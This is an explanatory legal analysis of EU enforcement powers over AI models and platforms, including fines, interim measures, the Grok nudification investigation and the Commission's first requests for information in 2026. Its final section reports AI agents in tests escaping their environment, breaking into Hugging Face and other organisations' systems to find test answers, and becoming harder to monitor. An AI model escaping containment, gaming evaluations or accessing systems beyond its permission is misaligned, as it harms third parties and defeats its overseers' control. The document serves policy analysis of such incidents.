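Some companies might find it worth paying the fine to keep refusing, though. A company that earns €3 billion a year in the EU from a model could prefer a single fine of €600 million to withdrawing it. Regulators usually deal with this through periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. Under the Digital Services Act, these can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion. The AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments for model providers, but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out grounds, a procedure or a maximum. The final regulation doesn't either, so the Commission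 would have trouble imposing them. It could presumably fine the company again if the refusal continued, but it would have to repeat the fining procedure.

#### The missing reference to Article 55

Point (a) covers only the general duties in Article 53, such as technical documentation, and the Article 54 requirement that providers outside the EU appoint a representative. It leaves out Article 55, which contains the four duties for models with systemic risk. The omission remained in the consolidated text of July 2026.

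If a provider reports serious incidents two months late, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request faster reporting. It can fine the provider for the past delays, because Article 101 covers breaches of any "relevant provisions" of the Act. It can use point (b) only if an evaluation of the model produces serious and substantiated concern, and late reports alone would not meet that condition.

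Lawmakers may have wanted a higher bar before the Commission intervenes in a company's safety work, or they may have made a drafting mistake. Either way, the Commission can more easily order a company to fix a missing copyright policy than to fix missing safety tests. The effect is limited because the Commission can treat many failures under Article 55 as evidence of the risk itself. For instance, poor protection of a dangerous model's weights makes theft more likely, so the Commission could request better security as a mitigation measure under point (b).

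### How an offer becomes a binding commitment

The AI Office may invite a provider to a structured dialogue before requesting information, access or measures. In a dialogue held before a request for measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can then make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

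The article does not require an evaluation before the Commission accepts a provider's commitments, so they can come sooner than a mitigation order. The provider also proposes the wording. In return, it can no longer freely drop what it promised, as Anthropic could when, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a "measure requested under Article 93", but a provider that offers a commitment has not, strictly speaking, received a request. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings when a provider breaks a binding commitment, but it doesn't create a separate fine, and an implementing act could hardly do so. The Commission might argue that its decision turned the offer into a requested measure. A safer course would be to formally request the same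 measure and fine the provider if it still didn't comply, or to fine it for any breach of Article 55 that the broken commitment revealed.

### Rights of defence before a fine

To fine a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can request an extension but has no right to one. The draft implementing regulation had allowed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

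The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that only supply evidence. A model provider could therefore attach thousands of pages of test results, but it would have to make its argument within the limit. MetLife, by comparison, sent US regulators more than 21,000 pages.

After the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The provider receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they can't share the contents with the company. This protects competitors, customers and others who supplied evidence, but it also means that the engineers who know the model best may never see some of the evidence about it. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers.

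The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten, and time spent in court does not count.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, measures prove ineffective, the provider supplied misleading information or the systemic risk changes significantly. The draft would have allowed this "at any time". Those words were removed, but the list of reasons begins with "including", so other reasons may also be enough. CCIA Europe wanted reopening to require significant new evidence, which would have given companies more certainty. However, a model's risks can change when users find a new way to use it, even if the first investigation was sound.

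#### A separate right to be heard on measures

The 21 days apply only before a fine. For a measure under Article 93, a provider's right to be heard comes from Article 94 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*), which gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product checks. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the provider as soon as possible after acting and promptly review the measure.

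### Interim measures without a clear legal basis

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the regulation does not limit how long they last.

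The AI Act's chapter on enforcement against model providers contains no such power. The European Commission's implementing regulation cites as its specific legal basis Article 92(6), on arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), on arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions taking a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that the Act grants interim powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend them to models. The second point is sound under the EURES case, *Parliament v Commission* (2014).

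Other EU laws strengthen the objection because they expressly grant the power. The Digital Services Act, as set out in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission order interim measures in proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, has a similar provision, set out in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*. Both laws require the order to apply for a specified period. The AI regulation has no such limit, and its power applies before proceedings begin rather than during them.

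EU judges have also enforced the limits on implementing powers. In September 2025 the General Court annulled decisions that set the supervisory fees of Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had set its method for counting users through implementing decisions, but the method was an essential element that belonged in a delegated act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

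#### The argument for an implied power

The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). In 1979 Camera Care, a dealer in Belfast, complained that the camera manufacturer Hasselblad had stopped supplying it, and asked the Commission to order supplies to resume during the investigation. The Commission refused because it saw no legal basis for such an order. The Court found one in the competition regulation of the time, which let the Commission order companies to end an infringement. It held that this power included interim measures where they were indispensable to keep a final decision from becoming "ineffectual or even illusory".

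The Court required that the case be urgent and that the measures prevent serious and irreparable damage or a situation that is intolerable for the public interest. The measures must also be temporary, go no further than necessary and respect the company's procedural rights.

By analogy, the Commission's power under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model could include the power to do so temporarily. Article 5(3) would then describe how the Commission uses a power the Act already implies. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it was in 1980, because lawmakers have since granted interim powers expressly in other laws. In the Act, they also made mitigation measures depend on an evaluation, which an interim order could bypass.

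Article 101 allows fines for refusing to comply with a measure under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim measures under an implementing regulation. Unless an interim order counts as a measure under Article 93, the Commission probably has neither a legal basis for it nor a fine to enforce it. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore do better to rely directly on Article 93(1)(c), where it has both, use the hearing rules' exception for urgent cases, and limit the order to a few weeks.

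CCIA Europe also objected that Article 5(3) gives the provider no right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act largely answers this, since it grants rights that an implementing regulation cannot remove. It is harder to answer the association's practical objection that an order to keep a model off the market could disrupt many products built on it and would achieve little against an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

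Uuk strongly supported the power because harm from a model can spread quickly, and he wanted the Commission to keep it after proceedings begin. The final text still limits it to the period before proceedings. The speed of harm is a persuasive policy reason for the power, but only lawmakers can give it a secure legal basis. The deadline for direct challenges to the regulation passed in October 2026, but a provider that receives an interim order can still challenge that order and argue that Article 5(3) is invalid.

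The Commission might not use the power often. In October 2019, *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* (Vesterdorf, 2019) noted that the Commission had not ordered interim measures in a competition case since 2001, despite having an express power to do so. The Commission ordered them against the chipmaker Broadcom that same month.

### From an alert to an order: a worked case

The facts and dates below are invented, except the minimum of 10 working days for comments. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Researchers on the scientific panel learn of a jailbreak that makes the model help with attacks on hospital networks.

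| Day | Step | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scientific panel sends the Commission a qualified alert | 90 |
| 5 | The Commission requests the company's hacking tests and records of misuse, with 15 days to reply | 91 |
| 25 | After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office starts an evaluation, and the Commission demands access to the model with and without filters | 92 |
| 95 | The outside experts report their results | 92 |
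| 100 | The AI Office invites the company to a structured dialogue | 93 |
| 120 | The dialogue ends without an acceptable offer, and the company gets 10 working days to comment on a draft order | 94 |
| 140 | The Commission requests mitigation measures, with 30 days to carry them out | 93 |

The experts ask beginners to break into copies of hospital networks, with 200 attempts in each condition. The beginners succeed 10 times with help from a year-old model, 80 times with the new model and no filters, and 70 times with the new model when the filters are on but they use the jailbreak. The jailbreak also works in several medical and office products that other companies have built on the new model.

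These results would probably amount to a serious and substantiated concern. The eightfold difference between the models suggests that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, the filters prevent only a few of the attacks, and the problem spreads through other companies' products. The provider's best reply might be that the copied networks were easier to break into than real ones. The Commission would need evidence on that point before it issued an order.

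During the dialogue, the company offers a new filter but no date for testing it. If it had offered to limit the model's hacking functions to vetted security researchers within two weeks and let outsiders repeat the experiment, the Commission could have made that offer binding and taken no further action. Instead, the Commission requests much the same measures under Article 93(1)(b). To order them, it does not first have to find that the company broke the law, because point (b) depends on the risk. An interim measure on day 10 would have required at least a prima facie infringement, such as a failure to mitigate the risk under Article 55.

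If the company ignores the order, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. The maximum is

3% × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the higher ceiling of €15 million applies, which is 5% of its turnover. The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. An actual fine could be far lower, since the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

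### Challenging the Commission in court

The company has about two months to ask the General Court to annul the order. The judges can decide only whether the order is lawful, so they can't replace it with milder measures. But they can change the amount of a fine, and can even increase it.

A lawsuit does not suspend a mitigation order. The company has to apply separately for a suspension and show a prima facie case, urgency and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. It must meet all three conditions, according to a court order in the legal database BAILII. EU judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable because a court can award money later. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore probably have to obey while the case continued, but a small developer might persuade the judges that losing its only model would put it out of business.

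### Models from before August 2025

PPC Land concludes that the Commission's full enforcement powers over these older models start on 2 August 2027, because their providers have until then to comply. That is clearly right for fines over breaches of Articles 53 and 55, which the providers do not have to follow before that date.

It is less clear whether the grace period for old models applies to evaluations and mitigation orders. The Commission could argue that these powers depend on a model's risk, so it could use them on an old model that proves dangerous in December 2026 without waiting for the grace period to end. The provider could answer that supplying access and carrying out measures are obligations under the Act, so the grace period covers them. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the powers better, but the Act's wording gives the provider a credible argument.

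According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the later deadline of August 2027 applies to a modified model if both it and the original reached the market before August 2025, but not if both came afterwards. If only the original was on the market before August 2025, the company that modified it may have to comply now, even though the original's provider has until August 2027 to prepare documentation that would help that company comply.

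## AI in deployed services: EU powers over platforms and AI systems

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the most advanced models, so they would not cover an older model behind a program that digitally undresses people in photographs. But a platform with 50 million users in the EU that builds this program into its app must address the risk under the Digital Services Act, whose systemic-risk duties apply to very large platforms and search engines.

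### Yearly assessments, mitigation and audits

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems" and from the way people use the service. They must do this at least once a year, and before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A platform that wants to launch an image generator in March may therefore have to assess it first, even if its yearly assessment isn't due until August.

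Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. The article lists options such as redesigning a feature, changing how moderators work or marking deepfakes that could pass for real. The company chooses among them and must consider how its choice affects users' rights, including freedom of expression.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit of whether the company has met its duties. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which is a weakness, although the Act limits the other work the auditor may do for it.

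The company must send its assessments, mitigation measures and audits to the Commission and publish them, as the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of the national regulators, explains in its second yearly report on systemic risks. The Code of Practice for AI models requires less openness, since its signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

The Act also expects the Board to identify best practices for reducing risk. According to the July 2026 report, generative AI features built into platforms can increase the risks to minors. But the report lists what companies do without calling any of it good practice, and it warns against treating the report as compliance guidance. A company has to consult guidelines to find the Commission's view of what is adequate.

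### The 2024 election guidelines

*Article 35* also lets the Commission issue guidelines on specific risks after a public consultation. The Commission first used this power in March 2024, about ten weeks before the elections to the European Parliament. Its guidelines recommended measures against risks to elections in general. A separate part on generative AI distinguished between services that people could use to create misleading content and services that could spread it.

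A search engine with a built-in chatbot, for example, belongs to the first group. The Commission recommended that such a service make its output detectable as AI-generated, for instance with watermarks, and test the chatbot for election-related misuse. It also recommended that the service base answers about voting on reliable sources where possible and warn users that the answers might contain mistakes. For services that spread content, such as social networks, the Commission recommended labelling deepfakes clearly, including in advertisements, and adapting and enforcing their terms of use accordingly.

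Little of this was new to the companies. In February 2024, 20 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, had promised at the Munich Security Conference to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A signatory that did nothing to keep its promise risked only criticism. The guidelines were not binding either, but they interpreted a binding duty. The Commission said that a platform that did not follow them would have to prove that its own measures were equally effective.

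This made the guidelines the default interpretation of Article 35. A platform that followed them could cite the Commission's own text. It could still reject a recommendation, but it then needed evidence for its alternative. Legally, the Commission probably cannot shift the burden of proof in this way, because Article 35 creates no presumption against companies that depart from guidelines. A platform facing a fine could argue that its measures were effective and that the Commission had to show otherwise. The recommendation to label deepfakes would be the hardest to dispute, because the Act itself lists marking them as a measure.

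The Commission has since been more open about using guidelines this way. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28, which covers a wider group of platforms. The European Board for Digital Services reports that the Commission uses the guidelines as "a benchmark" for supervision and enforcement.

The election guidelines have had no comparable test. The closest case is the Commission's investigation of TikTok. The Commission opened it on 17 December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, describes the case as still open. Investigators are checking, among other things, whether TikTok took enough account of Romania's regional and linguistic features, and the guidelines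 had recommended attention to local context. Any fine would still have to be based on Articles 34 and 35.

### X and Grok

Users of the social network X can ask Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, to alter photos in posts. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, users began asking it to undress real women and children on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. X restricted the feature on 8 January 2026. Grok had published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to an estimate The Decoder attributes to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

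The Commission asked X about Grok in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. In January 2026 it told X to preserve all internal documents on Grok until the end of that year, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

#### What the Commission alleges

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. X may also have launched functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks without first sending the Commission a separate risk assessment of Grok. The legal grounds are Articles 34(1)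 and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the Act, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted. On the same day, the Commission widened an older case against X to cover its switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

The second allegation looks easier to prove. The Commission would have to show that X could have expected the new functions to have a critical impact and launched them without sending an assessment. It would not have to show which safeguards would have been good enough. X might reply that its chatbot did not seem critical when it only wrote text, but that reply would be much weaker for a tool that edits photographs of real people.

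Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X has published assessed Grok. She examined the legal and technical links between X and the chatbot, and concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it. Her reading fits the words of Article 34. X could argue that Grok is a separate product, but if X could leave out an integrated tool because a sister company had built it, any platform could reduce its duties by reorganising its business.

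Vergnolle also quotes a report in which X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". That assessment would be hard to defend after January, but the Commission has to judge what X could have foreseen when it wrote the report.

#### No decision by December 2026

The Commission has not publicly prescribed a specific safeguard for Grok. According to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*, it could impose interim measures if X failed to make meaningful changes, accept commitments from X, or find a breach. X had restricted the image feature more than two weeks before the investigation began, which may explain why the Commission ordered no urgent measures.

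On 3 December 2026 the investigation was still open, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings. Other cases have gone further. In November the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reported a preliminary finding against the system that chooses videos for TikTok's users. In December the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, many of which use AI-made videos of celebrities. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, the measures the Commission wants include verifying advertisers and automatically detecting accounts that run such advertisements in bulk. Meta rejects the findings.

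Final decisions are much rarer. *Soziale Medien*, a report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen, counts 20 preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act and fines against three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million, in a case that did not concern Grok). Infokava, writing in the same week, counts only the fines against Temu and X. The Commission says it moves at this pace because its decisions must survive in court. It has some reason for caution. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine and that the US Justice Department has applied to support X. Still, an investigation that lasts years does little to help people whose pictures Grok altered in January.

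### The AI Office's new powers over AI systems

Until July 2026 the AI Act said little about how the AI Office would supervise an application such as Grok, as opposed to the model underneath. The European Union's amending regulation rewrote Article 75 and added Articles 75a to 75d. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or the same corporate group;
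- systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that are themselves one.

The first group has exceptions, including systems that banks or police forces provide and AI in products such as medical devices. These mostly stay with national or sectoral authorities. Grok on X falls into both groups. If the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections sells its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises the chatbot too, but if an unrelated company builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority normally supervises it.

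#### Investigation and inspection

The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A national authority that has good reasons to suspect one can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

The Office can ask a company for information through a simple request or a formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must reply to a formal decision. The Office can also order the company to explain its system, give access to it and keep documents.

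Under Article 75a, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If the company resists, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask for the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is needed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

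#### Commitments, orders and daily penalties

During an investigation, the company can offer commitments. If the AI Office finds them sufficient, Article 75b allows it to make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on misleading information.

Otherwise the Office sends the company preliminary findings, including the measures it is considering. If the Office then finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and fine it under Article 75c. Article 75d gives the company access to the file, with limits to protect confidential information, and requires the Office to publish its decisions.

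The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that blocks an inspection, ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. The Digital Services Act sets the same ceiling. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, these penalties could total €600 million after about seven months, which equals the largest single fine for refusing to fix a dangerous model.

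| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an order? | For mitigation, serious concern about a systemic risk after an evaluation, even without a breach | Normally a breach of the Act |
| Can officials inspect premises? | The Act gives no express power | Yes |
| What follows a broken commitment? | The case can be reopened, but there is no separate fine | A fine, daily penalties or both |
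| What is the highest fine? | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches, but 7% or €35 million for banned practices |
| Are there daily penalties? | The Act mentions them but sets no procedure or maximum | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The AI Office therefore has stronger coercive powers over a chatbot than over the model that might pose a systemic risk. Lawmakers could have aligned the two sets of powers in July 2026 but did not. One important advantage of the powers over models is that the Commission can act on a risk without first proving a breach.

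Most requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then the AI Office can use its powers over AI systems mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice but complied with both, the Office would have little to investigate under Article 75a.

### How the two Acts fit together

Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes a very large platform's own risk assessment, mitigation measures and audits under the Digital Services Act "the first point of entry" for examining AI in the platform. Commission staff who enforce that act may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for instance on whether a function is banned. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

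This spares a platform from assessing the same risk twice, but it works only if the platform's assessment covers the AI. X had no assessment of Grok to start from. Recital 118 of the AI Act's original preamble goes further for models built into such platforms. Under it, regulators should presume that the platform's risk management also satisfies the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A court is unlikely to extend that presumption to a model the platform had never assessed, though the recital does not state this limit.

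Recital 32 also requires the company's consent before officials use information obtained under one Act to enforce the other. Suppose the AI Office inspects xAI and finds a memo warning that Grok would undress children in images. Without the company's consent, staff investigating X under the Digital Services Act could not rely on the memo and would have to request it separately. The AI Office could probably use the memo in a case about Grok's underlying model, because Article 75a allows the Office to use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act.

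When the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both apply to the same conduct, the authorities must take earlier fines into account, so that the total stays proportionate and nobody is punished twice for one offence. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act and 7% for practices the AI Act bans.

The AI Act's ban on systems that make fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, too late to cover what Grok did in January. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. Her point is stronger for Grok, which the Digital Services Act already covered, than for a standalone "nudification" app. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the Digital Services Act applies to AI tools inside the services it covers but not to separate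 apps.

The Commission used the two Acts together on the day the ban began. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risk of spreading nudification apps and what they were doing about it (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). A small developer outside Europe may ignore the AI Act's ban, but it will find few customers if app stores remove its product and search engines stop showing it.

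## The first months of EU enforcement, August to December 2026

The European Commission first used its new powers over general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information to the companies that provide them. It sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. By early December it had not announced any model evaluations, mitigation orders or fines.

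### The first requests for information

Accounts of the first requests give different dates. Mätzler gives the earliest, 24 August, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. The requests became public two days later, when Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A law-firm article on Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which must be wrong because the press had already reported them by then. The Commission confirmed them again at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to the blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

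Some providers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name them. She told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. The questions covered three subjects:

- how the provider protects the model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it;
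- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the provider does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how the provider monitors use of the model after release.

In October, Virkkunen said the security questions also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Code of Practice covers all three subjects, so a company that had signed and followed it should have had most of the answers on file.

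The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) applies the figure of 30 to the safety and copyright requests combined. Either way, the number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is not public.

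The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider has to answer them. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one, Euractiv reports. Mätzler says supervision before August was very cooperative and takes the letters as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

### What the Commission knew about the break-ins

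The safety questions followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, used it to reach the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the test answers, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It disclosed the cases on 30 July.

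Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported. But Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements can be true, because providers report to the Commission and not to Parliament. Since the attack was public from 16 July, the officials presumably meant that OpenAI had contacted them before it named itself.

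OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises. This is the clearest case so far of the Commission replacing a voluntary arrangement with a binding one. The companies now risked a fine if their answers were false or incomplete.

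#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Whether the companies had to report these incidents is disputed. The answer depends on the Act's exemption for testing before release, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did file a serious-incident report, but Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company may not have had to.

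The exemption looks weak for at least one of the two models, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out. A model that has never been on the market is a harder case. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The exemption does not include this rule, so a provider fined on this basis would have a good reason to go to court. The rule would still be sensible, because a test that reaches another company's servers is hardly contained. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were already asking whether the Act should be changed to cover models still in testing.

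### The November questions and the gaps in incident reporting

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen revealed this to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

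Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This shows that the reporting duty leaves a good deal out, though it does not prove that anyone broke the law.

Part of the problem is that the Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, which it defines by their results, such as a death or serious harm to property. A break-in with no such result may not count, although the Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a platform for sharing code, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI's models had reportedly used RubyGems to communicate before they broke into Hugging Face (etailment, *EU-Kommission*,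 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but the company had decided, at least at first, whether the incident was serious enough to report.

A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Virkkunen told the journalists that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The Code's deadlines start only when a company notices an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time, even if the deadlines are made stricter. Better monitoring might fix this, and the Commission can ask for it under the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, which applies whether or not an incident has occurred.

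The victim of a break-in may know more than the provider, as Hugging Face did for several days, but it has no obvious formal channel for reporting to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels the Office has opened. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. An anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and the third channel is for companies that build on the provider's model. A hospital whose network an escaped agent has entered could use none of these unless it had such a connection to the provider. It could still write to the Office, but would have to rely on the Office to take the matter up.

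### No order or fine by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, request for mitigation measures, interim measure, binding commitment, fine or finding that the Act had been broken in relation to a provider of a general-purpose model. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests for information. She said that such requests were always the first step and that opening investigations was also possible.

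The Commission may have started an evaluation without announcing it, since it did not publicly name the companies that received its first requests. But unless an evaluation was already well advanced, a mitigation order was probably still months away.

Four months is a short time for a regulator. The US stability council spent 17 months reviewing the insurer MetLife, and the Commission's Grok investigation had produced no preliminary findings after ten months. But AI models change much faster than insurers, so a model found dangerous in an evaluation may no longer be its provider's most capable by the time the regulator issues an order.

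### How soon to use the powers

The European Commission describes the AI Office's "first tool of choice" as "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office and a provider discuss the provider's safety practices. The Commission planned to continue these dialogues after 2 August, if anything more intensively, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. The Office had been holding such talks for a year, and most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. Engineers will probably explain a weakness more openly in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked for possible fines.

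The Commission took a harder tone in September, when a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment. In an interview reported on 9 October, Virkkunen suggested that companies' warnings about their own products could be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The AI Office already had the power to restrict such a model.

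Critics wanted faster action even before the powers began. In July, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. She suggested that it could start with cyber risks, as long as it did not neglect biological risks and loss of control because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

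In the November letter to the heads of government in the European Council, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for the whole range of measures, "from evaluations to market removal and fines", in Uuk's summary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They argued that the EU should be able to check such claims, for instance about training compute or test results.

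Industry has mostly objected to how the Commission would use its powers rather than to a particular case, as CCIA Europe did in its comments on the draft implementing regulation. Business groups are divided, however. According to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face break-in.

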